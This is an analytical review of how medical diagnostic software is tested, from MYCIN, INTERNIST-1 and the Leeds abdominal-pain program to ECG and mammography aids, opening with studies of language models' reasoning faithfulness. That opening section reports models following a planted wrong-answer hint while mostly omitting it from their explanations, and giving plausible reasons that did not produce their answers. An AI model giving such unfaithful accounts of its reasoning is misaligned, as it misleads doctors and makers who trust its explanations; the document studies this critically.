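One way to test faithfulness is to remove a stated reason and see whether the answer changes. Afolabi and colleagues gave 100 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam to three commercial models, ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini Pro 2.5. Each model had to give an answer and up to five reasoning steps, and quote the part of the question that each step relied on. The team then blanked out one quoted passage at a time and asked again. Only about 10 percent of the removals changed the answer.

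In *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026) ran a similar test on six mostly smaller models and 150 questions. Removing a cited concept from the question changed the answer 23.3 percent of the time. The answer changed in 21 percent of cases when the model's original answer was correct and 40 percent when it was wrong. The team suspects that models often reach correct answers by shortcuts and then supply plausible clinical reasons.

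These figures make the problem look worse than it is, because a reason can contribute to an answer without being essential to it. Suppose MYCIN has two rules supporting one organism, with certainty factors of 0.4 and 0.3, and its next candidate stands at 0.25. Removing the evidence for either rule leaves the first organism ahead, with 0.3 or 0.4. Both reasons would fail the test, although MYCIN used both and reported them accurately. A doctor who diagnoses meningitis from a fever, a stiff neck and cloudy spinal fluid would also fail if the cloudy fluid alone was enough to convince her and so were the other two signs together. Afolabi and colleagues acknowledge that removing one step at a time cannot capture such combinations.

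This may also explain why correct answers scored lower. Questions that most models get right probably contain several clues to the same answer, so removing one has little effect. Bolla and colleagues found that scores rose with the difficulty of the question, though the hardest group had only 23 questions.

Chance can also raise the scores. One of the six models, OpenBioLLM, gave its usual answer only 73 percent of the time when asked the same question repeatedly. If the team used the same settings when it removed concepts, random variation could account for nearly all of that model's score of 28 percent. Chance matters much less for MedGemma, a medical model from Google that gave the same answer 96 percent of the time and scored 23 percent. Bolla and colleagues say that their test measures how a model's output responds to a change in the question and cannot show what happens inside the model.

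Afolabi and colleagues go too far when they write that removing steps improved predictions more often than it harmed them. They compared the share of removals that spoiled a correct answer with the share that rescued a wrong one, but ChatGPT had 92 correct answers and only eight wrong ones. The published figures for ChatGPT imply that removing a step spoiled a correct answer about 5 percent of the time and rescued a wrong one about a third of the time, or roughly five answers spoiled for every three rescued. Average accuracy accordingly fell a little for all three models.

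### Planting a false reason

In another experiment, Afolabi and colleagues added a line to each question stating that a particular wrong option was correct, so they knew what was influencing the models' answers. The models chose that option in 74 to 85 percent of cases, and their accuracy fell by 65 to 74 percentage points. ChatGPT and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint in their explanations. Claude mentioned it about half the time, but followed it about as often as the others.

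This is better evidence of unfaithful reasons than the removal tests, because spare clues cannot account for it. The models would mostly have answered correctly without the hint, so an explanation based only on the patient's symptoms omits the hint that changed the answer. The team used a program to search for certain phrases acknowledging the hint, and may have missed subtle acknowledgements. Not every irrelevant cue affected the models' answers. When the worked examples in the prompt always had the correct answer in position B, the models did not favor B in the next question.

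Doctors often give hospital programs something close to the hint "the correct answer is B". A referral letter may name the wrong disease, or a doctor may type in her own suspicion and ask the model to check it. If the model responds to her suspicion as these models responded to the hint, it will repeat her opinion with new clinical reasons, and she will mistake it for an independent second opinion.

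Other researchers read the evidence more favourably. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) scored ten models' diagnoses and stated reasoning against an expert panel's. Across 3,033 case-model pairs, the two scores had a correlation of 0.85 and always differed by less than three points. The researchers concluded that this rules out superficial pattern-matching.

The correlation should reassure a doctor who wants medically sensible reasons, because a model that gets the diagnosis right usually gives reasons the panel would accept. But it doesn't show that the reasons produced the diagnosis. A model that guessed the disease and then gave the textbook case for it would show the same correlation, since its reasons would score well only when its guess was right. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) likewise notes that a model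 can be correct and complete even when its stated reasoning did not cause its answer, so only an experiment that changes something can test faithfulness. The tests so far also use examination questions, and the review found none that combines a scoring scheme with free text and a patient followed over time.

### What a doctor can check for herself

A plausible justification may be useful even if it is not faithful. Suppose a language model suggests tuberculosis and cites a shadow in the upper lung, weight loss and a stay in a crowded hostel. The doctor can look at the film, weigh the patient and ask where he has been living. If all three are true, she has her own reasons to test for tuberculosis, however the model arrived at the suggestion. MYCIN could not have given her more information about the patient, though it could have displayed the rules it used.

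To repair a fault, however, the makers need an accurate trace of how the program reached its answer. If the model responded to the word "hostel" and ignored the film, a maker who believes its explanation will look for the fault in how it reads shadows. The correction will fail, and the model will repeat the mistake with the next patient. A doctor who asks the makers for an answer depends on their knowing more about the program than its explanation reveals.

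She also has to remember that a justification is one-sided. All three facts may be correct even if the patient has an old scar that looks exactly the same on a film from five years ago. If the explanation omits the old film, she can check every reason in it and still be misled. One test in American law requires that she be able to review the conclusion independently. To do that, she needs the patient's record and enough time to look for what the explanation left out.

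If a network detects a disease from a pattern in the image that no radiologist can see, the doctor can't confirm the finding by looking harder. She can order another test, if one exists and the patient can wait for it. Otherwise she has to rely, as Lysaght and colleagues suggest, on how often the program has been right about patients like hers.

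## Tests of accuracy against known diagnoses and expert panels

Testers measure a program's accuracy by entering the findings of patients who already have a reference diagnosis and counting how often the program's answer matches. They usually give doctors the same cases for comparison. Nobody acts on the program's answer, so the test costs little and puts no patient at risk. It can show whether a program combines findings as well as a doctor does. Whether the program would score as well in an ordinary clinic depends on how the testers chose the cases, who collected the findings, and what counted as a correct answer.

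### One heart program, three observers

By 1961 Warner's team had tried its heart program on 36 patients whose diagnoses came from catheter studies and surgery. The program's most probable diagnosis was right at least as often as the diagnoses of three experienced cardiologists given the same clinical information. The team thought 36 cases were too few to measure the program's accuracy.

In 1963, Toronto, Veasy and Warner reported a fuller test in *Evaluation of a Computer Program for Diagnosis of Congenital Heart Disease*. They compared the program with three physicians who made 202 observations on 74 patients. Each physician filled in the program's checklist and wrote down his own diagnoses, with a probability for each. The team gave credit for any list that gave the correct diagnosis a probability of at least 1 percent.

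| Who examined the patient | Observations | Physician listed the correct diagnosis | Program listed it from his findings | Average probability he gave it | Average probability the program gave it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced pediatric cardiologist | 56 | 95% | 89% | 76% | 73% |
| Clinical physiologist | 72 | 96% | 93% | 63% | 67% |
| Third-year resident | 74 | 76% | 88% | 48% | 50% |
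| All three | 202 | 88% | 90% | 61% | 62% |

Overall, the program was about as accurate as the physicians, but the results varied with who had examined the patient. The program listed the correct diagnosis for the resident's patients much more often than he did, so he had often recorded the right signs without drawing the right conclusion. But it gave that diagnosis an average probability of only 50 percent from his findings, compared with 73 percent from the cardiologist's. The physicians did not all see the same patients, which may explain part of the gap, but Toronto and colleagues attributed it mainly to the quality of the observations. The program's accuracy should therefore differ between a hospital where residents do most of the examining and one where cardiologists do.

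The 1 percent rule is also generous. The paper ends with five cases for readers to test themselves on, and the program ranked the correct diagnosis first in three of them. For one infant, it gave transposed great vessels a probability of 56 percent and truncus arteriosus, the actual defect, only 11 percent. All five cases count as successes under the 1 percent rule. That may be fair if the doctor wants a reminder of what to consider, but a surgeon planning an operation needs the first answer to be right. The average probability is a stricter measure because the probabilities on a list can't total more than 100 percent, so each extra disease leaves less for the others.

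### Abdominal pain in Leeds

In 1971 the surgeon Tim de Dombal and his colleagues ran a test at the General Infirmary in Leeds on patients who arrived with sudden abdominal pain. As Hasman notes in a later commentary, they chose this complaint because it is common, it has only a handful of frequent causes, and surgery often reveals the cause within hours.

The team studied 304 patients over 11 months, nearly everyone whom one surgical unit admitted as an emergency within a week of the pain starting. It left out a baby, an unconscious patient, and one person whose appendicitis was still in doubt after an operation. The program used what the registrar, a surgeon in specialist training, found when he first examined each patient. The surgeons did not see the program's answer.

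The program's first choice matched the final diagnosis in 279 patients, or 91.8 percent. The registrars, whose findings the program used, were right 77 percent of the time, and the most senior surgeon to see each patient was right 79.6 percent of the time. The senior surgeon often saw the patient some hours later, when the signs had become clearer, so the comparison probably favored the surgeon.

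The program recognized 84 of the 85 cases of appendicitis and wrongly diagnosed appendicitis in six patients with "non-specific" pain, meaning pain for which nobody found a cause needing surgery. The senior surgeons recognized 75 cases and wrongly diagnosed appendicitis in 27 patients with non-specific pain. Surgeons may deliberately diagnose appendicitis in doubtful cases because a burst appendix is worse than an unnecessary operation, and a simple count of errors doesn't reflect that difference. This caution can't explain the whole gap, because the surgeons also put six patients with appendicitis in the non-specific group and waited more than eight hours before operating on them.

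The reference diagnosis was weaker than it looks for the 149 patients, almost half the total, who ended up in the non-specific group. Some had an operation that found nothing, but others got better and went home. If someone had mild appendicitis that settled by itself, the team would have recorded it as non-specific and counted the program as correct for agreeing. The non-specific group accounts for 19 of the program's 37 extra correct answers.

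Eight patients had a condition the program did not cover, such as a bleeding ovarian cyst, and the doctors could not agree on which findings to enter for two others. The team counted all ten as failures. Without them, the program would have scored 94.9 percent.

### The same program among different patients

The Leeds score applies to one surgical ward. A program based on Bayes' formula can lose accuracy as soon as another department uses it, even for the same disease.

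Suppose that a patient has either appendicitis or non-specific pain, and that her findings are three times as common in appendicitis. On the Leeds ward, which had 85 cases of appendicitis and 149 of non-specific pain, her probability of appendicitis is 63 percent. Doctors in an emergency department also see patients they will soon send home. If the ratio of non-specific pain to appendicitis is four times as high there as on the ward, the same findings give a probability of only 30 percent. A program that still uses the ward's base rates will print 63 percent, and the error will not be visible in the printout.

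The Leeds group took its method to the emergency department of its own hospital. Wilson, Wilson and colleagues (1977), in *Diagnosis of acute abdominal pain in the accident and emergency department*, began with 1,537 patients over 13 months. Even for this move within one hospital, the researchers had to decide who counted as a patient with acute abdominal pain. They excluded 341 patients, or 22 percent, because the pain had lasted more than a week, was incidental to another condition, or had gone by the time of the visit. Doctors diagnosed the remaining 1,196 using a structured case sheet, and the program then made its own diagnosis.

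Base rates can also go out of date when a program stays at the same site. Warner's heart program assumed that 10 percent of the patients sent to the laboratory had normal hearts, a figure based on earlier patients there. In the 1963 test, normal hearts made up 31.7 percent of the 128 observations by two of the physicians.

Toronto and colleagues had a good way to look for such faults, which was to add up the probabilities the program gave each diagnosis over all the observations and compare the total with the number of patients who had it. The program's total was too low for normal hearts, at 24.1 percent, and for atrial septal defect, a hole between the upper chambers of the heart, at 13.6 percent when the true share was 18.2 percent. The physicians' total was also too low for normal hearts, at 24.2 percent. A hospital that adopted the program could make the same check on its own patients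 if it confirmed their diagnoses.

Updating the base rates would not help if doctors at the new hospital used the same word for a different sign. Suppose that surgeons at one hospital record a certain kind of tenderness in 70 percent of patients with appendicitis and 20 percent of those with non-specific pain. Surgeons at another hospital record it only when the patient cries out, which happens in 40 percent and 5 percent of those groups. With the mix of patients on the Leeds ward, a patient without the sign has an 18 percent chance of appendicitis at the first hospital and a 26 percent chance at the second. If the second hospital uses the first one's figures, the program will underestimate the chance of appendicitis in every patient who doesn't cry out.

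A structured case sheet helps because every doctor answers the same questions, but doctors may still mean different things by "tender", and a test by the program's own builders may never reveal this. *Computer Diagnosis of Congenital Heart Disease* (Reale, Maccacaro and colleagues, 1968) examined the mathematical approach in 1,184 patients, all with a precise diagnosis from catheterization, surgery or autopsy. One author personally saw each patient. This probably kept the definitions of the signs fairly constant, but the study didn't show what would happen when doctors outside the team filled in the form.

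A hospital abroad that has no suitable records for making its own table could ask its surgeons to estimate the frequencies. *Computer-Assisted Diagnosis of Abdominal Pain using “Estimates” Provided by Clinicians* (Leaper, Horrocks and colleagues, 1972) tested this on 472 patients. The program made about 42 more wrong diagnoses with six clinicians' estimates than with figures from 600 real patients. Estimates are therefore a poor substitute for records if a hospital can collect them, but the program was still right 82 percent of the time with estimates, which may be useful where senior surgeons are scarce.

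*Computer aided diagnosis of acute abdominal pain* (Adams, Chan and colleagues, 1986) reports a later trial of the program in eight centres with more than 250 doctors, but the trial tested how doctors performed with the program's help.

### When experts have to supply the answer

Surgery can show whether an appendix was inflamed, but a doctor's choice of antibiotic before the laboratory has identified the organism can't be checked in the same way. Several choices may be reasonable, and a drug that works may still have been a poor choice given what was known at the time. The Stanford group therefore had experts judge MYCIN's advice.

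An earlier evaluation of MYCIN, on blood infections, was hard to interpret because it was not blinded and the specialists disagreed about the best treatment. The next evaluation, reported by Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979) in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, used ten difficult meningitis cases from a county hospital's records. A physician who did not know how MYCIN worked selected them to include tuberculous, fungal, viral and bacterial infections. MYCIN, five Stanford specialists, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student each prescribed treatment from the same written summaries. With the treatment the patients had received, this made ten prescriptions for each case.

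Eight specialists from other institutions then rated all 100 prescriptions without knowing who had written them or that one of the prescribers was a program. They marked a prescription as acceptable if it matched their own or seemed a reasonable alternative.

| Prescriber | Acceptable ratings out of 80 | Cases in which the treatment missed a treatable organism |
|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 0 |
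| Highest-rated Stanford specialist | 50 (62.5%) | 1 |
| Doctors who treated the patients | 46 (57.5%) | 0 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 1 |
| Lowest-rated Stanford specialist | 34 (42.5%) | 0 |
| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 3 |

MYCIN got the highest rating, but it led the best specialist by only two ratings out of 80. The team's statistical test showed that the ten prescribers differed from one another, but the student's score alone may have been nearly enough to produce that result. The test did not show that MYCIN was better than the specialists. It is safer to conclude that MYCIN performed about as well as they did on these ten cases, which was still impressive for a program in 1979.

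The best of the ten prescribers scored only 65 percent, largely because the judges disagreed. In a case of meningococcal meningitis, MYCIN prescribed penicillin, as did four of the eight judges. The other four would have added a second drug and called penicillin alone unacceptable. When judges split evenly like this and each accepts only his own choice, no prescriber can score above 50 percent on that case. The highest possible score on the test therefore depends on how much the judges agree.

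The judges' ratings also did not always match whether the prescribed drugs covered the patient's infection. The lowest-rated specialist never missed a treatable organism, while the highest-rated one did. The county hospital's doctors never missed one either, but they often managed this by prescribing several drugs at once. In eight cases they gave two or three, and in six of those one drug or none would have been enough. Yu's team was right to report both the judges' ratings and the missed organisms, because counting only missed organisms would favor prescribing extra drugs, which expose the patient to extra side effects.

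### Hard cases and missing diseases

INTERNIST-1, the University of Pittsburgh's large program for internal medicine, had a harder task than the programs for the heart, the abdomen and meningitis, because it covered more than 500 diseases and could diagnose several in one patient. Its builders gave each finding numerical ratings for how strongly it suggests a disease, how often patients with the disease have it, and how important it is to explain.

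The program turned these numbers into points. A finding that pointed to only one disease was worth 80 points, and one that most often came from that disease was worth 20. The disease lost up to 30 points for each expected finding that the patient lacked, and up to 40 for each finding that it left unexplained. For example, a disease that gained 20 points for one finding and 10 for another, but lost 15 for an absent sign and 10 for an unexplained symptom, would have 5 points. The program reached a definite diagnosis only if the leading disease was at least 90 points ahead of its nearest competitor, or had no competitor. Otherwise it asked more questions, and if it still couldn't reach a diagnosis, it printed a ranked list.

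*INTERNIST-1, An Experimental Computer-Based Diagnostic Consultant for General Internal Medicine* (Miller, Pople and Myers, 1982) reports a test of the program on published conferences from Massachusetts General Hospital, in which an expert discusses a difficult case before a pathologist reveals the answer. The program's builders had already used many published cases to improve it, so they took their test cases from 1969, a year they had not used. The 19 test cases had 43 major diagnoses.

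| | INTERNIST-1 | Hospital's doctors | Expert discussants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and definite | 17 | 23 | 29 |
| Correct but tentative (first on an unresolved list) | 8 | 5 | 6 |
| Missed | 18 | 15 | 8 |
| Wrong diagnoses named | 11 | 13 | 13 |

The program found 58 percent of the diagnoses in a set of very difficult cases, while the hospital's doctors found 65 percent and the discussants 81 percent. The program made slightly fewer incorrect diagnoses than the doctors.

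The team selected these 19 cases from 42, however, and rejected the other 23 because at least one major diagnosis in each was missing from the knowledge base, which covered an estimated 70 to 75 percent of the major diagnoses in internal medicine. Miller and colleagues argued that including these cases would be unfair, since the program could not diagnose a disease outside its knowledge base. Excluding them is reasonable in a test of the program's reasoning, but it overstates how well the program would serve patients in general. If the program finds 58 percent of the diagnoses it covers, and covers about three-quarters of the major ones, it will find roughly 44 percent of all major diagnoses, while the doctors' 65 percent needs no such adjustment.

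Researchers also exclude patients when they require a firm reference diagnosis. To test Quick Medical Reference, INTERNIST's successor, one group screened the charts of 1,144 consecutive patients on a teaching unit. Only 154 were eligible. A patient could qualify, for example, if a doctor had referred them with an undiagnosed illness and the diagnosis was later proven. The result applies to about one patient in seven, and readers can infer little from it about patients whose illness nobody ever identified.

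Every patient in a published conference has something seriously wrong, so these cases can show how often a program finds an unusual disease but not how often it would suggest one for someone with a cold. The discussant also knows that the hospital chose the case because it was unusual, which may make him more willing to name a rare disease than he would be in his own clinic.

INTERNIST-1 also depended on a person to describe each case using its vocabulary of about 3,550 findings, which could not express the order in which findings appeared. In one case it could not tell whether the pancreas or the liver was pressing on the stomach, and it diagnosed a liver tumour in a patient with pancreatitis. In another, it attributed low blood potassium to a brain disturbance caused by liver disease. Low potassium can contribute to that disturbance, so the program should have looked for something else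 that had lowered the potassium. Its builders concluded that it was not reliable enough for clinical use, and they never intended the 19 cases to show that it was.

### How long a list may be

By the 1990s several diagnostic programs were on sale, but buyers could not easily compare them, because each company used its own cases and vocabulary. Few outsiders had studied how well the programs performed. *Performance of four computer based diagnostic systems* (1994) tested DXplain, Iliad, Meditel and Quick Medical Reference on 105 difficult cases, which ten expert clinicians had summarized from actual patients. The researchers entered the cases in each program's own terms. Each program listed the correct diagnosis in between 52 and 71 percent of cases, and none was best on every measure.

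A list that includes the correct diagnosis is useful only if the doctor can pick it out. On average, the experts considered between 19 and 37 percent of each program's suggestions relevant. At those rates, a list of 20 diseases would include 13 to 16 irrelevant ones, each of which might lead to a blood test or a scan. Scoring programs only on whether the correct disease appears somewhere in the list encourages their makers to lengthen it. If the 20 most common diseases account for 40 percent of a clinic's patients, a card printed with their names would list the correct diagnosis for 40 percent of patients without using any information about them. The card would have done far worse on these 105 difficult cases, so the programs' scores reflect some skill.

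On average, the lists also omitted more than half of the diagnoses that the experts had thought reasonable. But each program suggested about two diagnoses per case that the experts had not thought of and found relevant when they saw them. This supports the modest claim that such a program can remind doctors of diagnoses they have overlooked. The study recommended that physicians use the programs only if they could pick out the relevant suggestions and ignore the rest, which excludes the doctors who need the most help.

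It also matters why a program misses a diagnosis. Berner, Jackson and Algina (1996) later analysed the same 105 cases in *Relationships Among Performance Scores of Four Diagnostic Decision Support Systems*, scoring separately whether the patient's disease was in a program's knowledge base and whether it appeared on the program's list. A maker can add a disease that is missing from the knowledge base, but if the disease is there and the program still doesn't list it, the fault lies in the weights, the method or the description of the case. Reporting both figures also avoids having to choose between removing cases whose disease is not in the knowledge base, as in the INTERNIST evaluation, and counting them as failures, as at Leeds.

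### Language models working alone

A language model accepts a case history in ordinary prose, so nobody has to translate it into 3,550 approved terms. It also does not rely on a fixed list of diseases that might be incomplete. These are improvements on the programs of 1994, but the way people test the models can reintroduce the same weaknesses.

In the experiments by Afolabi and colleagues, ChatGPT-5 answered 92 of the 100 exam questions correctly, but the questions were multiple choice. Because the options included the correct disease, the model didn't have to produce it unprompted, so the test resembles INTERNIST's without the 23 awkward cases. The examiner had also selected the relevant findings and usually described them correctly. The score shows that a model can apply a great deal of medical knowledge to a tidy case.

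Published hard cases are a better test if the model has to name the disease itself, but the model may have been trained on the same cases. Language models learn from enormous amounts of text, which can include a medical journal's case report along with the pathologist's answer, or a later article that discusses it. The Pittsburgh team could avoid this problem by choosing cases from a year it had not used. Someone testing a language model needs cases that appeared after its makers collected the training text, or unpublished records. Even then, all the patients will be seriously ill, and a doctor will have written up each case as a puzzle with a solution.

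Hospital cases are closer to what a doctor faces. The 2026 evaluation that compared ten models with an expert panel on inpatient diagnosis used about 300 cases for each model, compared with ten for MYCIN and 19 for INTERNIST. With that many cases, a difference between two models is much less likely to be due to chance. But if the panel's members disagree as often as the meningitis specialists did, a model can lose points for a defensible answer, and a model that makes the same mistakes as the panel will gain points. Reporting how often the panel's members disagreed would help readers judge how much a difference of a few points between models matters.

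Patient records can also inflate a model's measured accuracy, because they show what the doctors suspected. If a patient comes in short of breath and the doctor orders a scan of the arteries in the lungs, the order suggests that the doctor suspects a blood clot. A model that is given the order and outputs "blood clot" gets credit for the doctor's idea. The Leeds team avoided most of this problem by entering only what the registrar had found at his first examination. Testers can do the same with a modern record by cutting it off before the first order and removing the doctor's list of suspected diseases.

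Researchers who use old records will still be testing the model on what one doctor noticed and chose to write down. The heart program's results depended heavily on who had examined the patient, and a planted wrong answer easily misled the language models that Afolabi and colleagues tested. The 1963 test showed how to measure the examining doctor's effect. Several doctors would examine each patient separately and write their own notes, and the model would get each set in turn. This would cost much more than downloading old records, but a hospital would learn how the model performs with notes like those its own doctors write.

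## Records and trials of systems in clinical use

When doctors use a program on their own patients, the result depends on what they do with its answer as well as whether it is right. The abdominal pain program was one of the first to get a large test in clinical use. Adams and colleagues installed it at eight British centres and compared 12,662 patients who came in with acute abdominal pain afterwards to 4,075 who had come in before.

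### Abdominal pain at eight centres

The centres ranged from the northeast of England to the south coast. The first doctor to see each patient, usually a junior one, filled in a structured form. A small computer then used Bayes' formula to compare the findings with those of 6,000 earlier patients from 13 countries.

| | Before | With the program |
|---|---|---|
| First doctor's diagnosis correct | 45.6% | 65.3% |
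| Surgical team's diagnosis correct after tests | 57.9% | 74.2% |
| Appendix already perforated, among patients with appendicitis | 23.7% | 11.5% |
| Operations that found nothing needing emergency surgery, per year | 313 | 174 |
| Decisions that delayed necessary surgery by 24 hours or otherwise endangered life | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| Deaths | 1.20% | 0.92% |

The fall in deaths could easily be chance (p = 0.34), but the other improvements were too large for that.

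Part of the rise in accuracy came from doctors recording a diagnosis more often. A blank counted as an error, and the share of patients for whom the first doctor wrote no diagnosis fell from 14 to 2 percent. If the doctors had diagnosed that additional 12 percent of patients before they had the program, and had been right as often as in their other diagnoses, their accuracy would have risen by about six points, a third of the actual gain.

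The reference diagnosis was the discharge diagnosis, made by surgical teams that could have seen the program's answer. If the program called a pain non-specific and the patient got better and went home, "non-specific" probably became the final diagnosis too. Recording a perforated appendix depends less on judgment. The perforation rate among appendicitis cases could still have fallen if surgeons had begun to remove more mildly inflamed appendixes, but appendicitis made up about 12 percent of all cases in the first period and 13 percent in the second. Perforations fell from 28 to about 15 per 1,000 patients with abdominal pain, so patients who needed surgery seem to have got it sooner.

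The program's first choice was right in 68 percent of the 5,739 cases in which doctors used it and later learned the final diagnosis. That was far below its 91.8 percent in the original Leeds test, but junior doctors were now supplying the findings and the comparison patients came from all over the world. The program was still right much more often than the junior doctors had been by themselves.

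### Forms, feedback or computer

The doctors received structured forms and feedback as well as a program, and at four of the centres Adams and colleagues tried to find out which had helped. They divided 112 doctors into four groups. One group used only the forms, the second also used the computer, the third used the forms and received regular feedback on its own performance, and the fourth had all three.

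First-diagnosis accuracy rose from 45.7 to 56.7 percent with forms alone, and to 64.8 percent with forms and the computer. When doctors also received feedback, every hospital averaged at least 68 percent. The forms thus added 11 points and the computer another eight, although in a statistical analysis the two contributions were about the same size. A form makes doctors ask every question on it, including those they would otherwise skip late at night. Adams and colleagues accepted that it would be "facile" to credit the computer with the whole improvement, since the package had encouraged inexperienced doctors to do the work properly.

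The researchers had also considered the Hawthorne effect, in which people work better because they know someone is studying them, and thought they had dealt with it by starting the different aids at different times. That is only partly convincing, because they were watching all the groups throughout. At Leeds in the early 1970s, surgeons' results had improved sharply during a trial of the program and slipped back towards their old level after the trial ended.

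De Dombal, Dallos and McAdam (1991), in *Can computer aided teaching packages improve clinical care*, went on to compare the kinds of help in 12,506 patients at two hospitals. Doctors did better with forms and the computer's advice than with forms alone. They did at least as well with forms and a computer teaching package, which trained them but gave no opinion on individual patients. If that is right, a hospital could get much of the benefit without giving doctors a machine's conclusion to check or overrule.

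In *Computer-Aided Diagnosis*, Graham Sutton (1989) criticized research on the acute abdomen for poor trial design, selective reporting and "spurious conclusions". He agreed that patients had done better after the program arrived, but attributed much of this to the forms and some of it to feedback, and wanted future work to focus on those. His *How Accurate is Computer-Aided Diagnosis?*, published the same year, reported on 6,962 cases at three Scottish hospitals. The program was right in 48 to 59 percent of them, an amended version in 56 to 62 percent, and the clinicians in 65 percent. He concluded that programs based on Bayes' formula had no useful role in diagnosing abdominal pain.

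His figures do not fully support that conclusion. They are a good reason not to let the program decide, but a program less accurate than the doctor can still help if it catches mistakes the doctor would miss and the doctor can tell when to follow its advice. Makers of mammography software soon relied on this argument.

Most hospitals gave up the program for more practical reasons. Seven health districts in northwest England introduced it in 1987, and only two were still using it routinely after 12 months. For *Computer aided diagnosis of abdominal pain*, Clyma and Lancaster (1993) interviewed the people involved and heard about consultants who did not support it, junior doctors who disliked it, and too little clerical help. In the eight-centre study, research assistants operated the computer for 30 percent of the patients for whom doctors were meant to use it. Nearly a third of the users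 who answered a survey said it took too long when they were busy, which gave busy doctors without an assistant a good reason not to use it.

### Electrocardiograms and the second signature

Computer reading of the electrocardiogram, a tracing of the heart's electrical activity, spread much further because it requires no extra typing from the doctor. The machine that records the tracing also filters out noise, finds each heartbeat, measures the waves, and prints a diagnosis at the top of the page. American machines now produce more than 100 million such interpretations a year, according to *The Computerized ECG* (Smulyan, 2018). The machines save physicians reading time and get most normal tracings right.

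Hospitals combined computer readings of electrocardiograms with over-reading, in which a physician checks the tracing and confirms or changes the computer's statement. Three American heart societies endorsed the practice in *Recommendations for the standardization and interpretation of the electrocardiogram* (Kligfield, Gettes and colleagues, 2007). They thought the programs were improving but that a physician still had to confirm every reading, partly because different manufacturers' machines could measure the same heartbeats differently enough to change the diagnosis.

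Sahashi, Chugh and Ouyang (2025), in *Factors associated with physician modifications to automated ECG interpretations*, compared the computer's first report with the physician's final one for 159,630 ECGs recorded between 2011 and 2023. Physicians had altered 31.3 percent of the reports. This counts any difference in wording, so some of the changes may have been trivial. But physicians also deleted "anterior infarct", meaning damage to the front of the heart from a blocked artery, from 44.6 percent of the reports that mentioned it. Comparing the two reports doesn't reveal which was right, or how often physicians accepted a wrong reading.

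Lindow, Kron and colleagues (2019), in *Erroneous computer-based interpretations of atrial fibrillation and atrial flutter*, checked computer readings of electrocardiograms from 31 primary care centres in southern Sweden. These heart rhythm disorders raise the risk of stroke, and doctors often treat them with anticoagulants, which slow clotting but can cause serious bleeding. Over six months, the computer reported one or the other disorder in 988 patients. Experts reread the electrocardiograms and found that 89 of these patients, or 9 percent, had neither. Extra heartbeats usually caused the error.

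The notes contained the primary care doctor's own reading in 77 of the 89 cases. The doctor had corrected the computer in 41 of these and accepted its error in 36. Twelve patients started anticoagulants they didn't need, though the records showed no major bleeds among them. In nine cases the doctor asked a cardiologist, who identified the rhythm correctly every time.

The doctors' corrections raised the share of accurate diagnoses among the 988 patients from 91 percent to about 95 percent, assuming the doctors left all the correct readings alone. Lindow and colleagues checked the doctors' notes only where the computer was wrong, so they did not test that assumption or measure any harm from over-reading. They also excluded patients whose atrial fibrillation the computer had missed.

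Hospital doctors seem to catch more of these errors. In a 2004 study by Bogun and colleagues, whose abstract Dr. Smith's ECG Blog reproduces, the computer wrongly reported atrial fibrillation in 382 patients. The doctor who ordered the test failed to correct the error in 92 of them, or 24 percent. The failure rate among the Swedish primary care doctors was almost twice that. *Computer interpreted electrocardiograms* warns that inexperienced physicians may accept the automated diagnosis uncritically.

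A British study of screening in older people allows an estimate of the harm. *Accuracy of diagnosing atrial fibrillation on electrocardiogram by primary care practitioners* reports a sensitivity of 80 percent and a specificity of 92 percent for general practitioners, and 83 and 99 percent for the software. Together they reached a sensitivity of 92 percent and a specificity of 91 percent, which fits a rule of flagging a patient if either does. Under that rule, the percentages imply that the doctors and the software both flagged about 71 percent of the patients with the disorder (80 + 83 − 92), and almost nobody without it. The figures below apply these percentages to 1,000 people, of whom 70 have atrial fibrillation, roughly the proportion in the study.

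| Who decides | Cases found, out of 70 | False alarms among 930 |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor alone | 56 | 74 |
| Software alone | 58 | 9 |
| Flag if either does | 64 | 84 |
| Software flags, doctor may veto | about 50 | almost none |

The last row is approximate because the doctors and the software did not read exactly the same tracings. It shows the doctor's veto removing nine false alarms but losing eight real cases. That is a poor trade-off if a stroke is worse than an unnecessary prescription, though a cardiologist might do much better. A rule that requires only a physician's confirmation does not distinguish between cardiologists and the doctors in this row.

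Patients with suspected heart rhythm problems may wear a recorder for days, and technicians search the recording before a physician sees the result. Johnson, Zadrozniak and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence for direct-to-physician reporting of ambulatory electrocardiography*, suggest removing this human check and sending a neural network's report straight to the physician, who would still decide how to act on it. They found that technicians were 14 times as likely as the network to miss a critical rhythm, though the network raised more false alarms, 12 per 1,000 patient-days against the technicians' five.

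### Marks on mammograms

A team of medical physicists and radiologists at the University of Chicago began large-scale work on computer-aided detection in the 1980s, after attempts in the 1960s to replace the radiologist had failed. One member of the team explained the reasoning in *Computer-Aided Diagnosis in Medical Imaging* (Doi, 2007). A program that reads films alone has to be at least as good as a radiologist, but one that offers a second opinion can be considerably worse, as long as it points out some lesions she would have missed and she can easily dismiss its mistakes.

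The second condition is hard to meet. Doi estimates that the best commercial systems of 2007 found 98 percent of the clusters of tiny calcium specks that can indicate breast cancer, with one false mark for every four images. A screening examination usually has four images, so screening 1,000 women would produce about 1,000 false marks. If five of the women have cancer, the radiologist has to dismiss about 200 false marks for each woman with the disease, without also dismissing the mark on her cancer.

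The United States Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the first commercial system for screening mammograms in 1998, and Medicare agreed to pay for its use in 2002, which gave clinics a reason to buy it whether or not it helped. *History and status of CAD and quantitative image analysis* (Giger, Chan and Boone, 2008) lists six studies in which radiologists read each mammogram and recorded their opinion before looking at the computer's marks. After they looked at the marks, the number of cancers found rose by 1.4 to 19.5 percent, and the number of women called back for more tests rose by 5.8 to 26 percent. In five of the six studies, callbacks rose by a larger percentage than cancers found.

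A study like this favors the program, because a radiologist who uses the marks only to add women to the recall list can't find fewer cancers after seeing them than before. The study also requires her to commit to a decision before each look at the marks, which nobody enforces in a busy clinic. It therefore doesn't show how carefully she would read if she expected the computer to catch whatever she missed.

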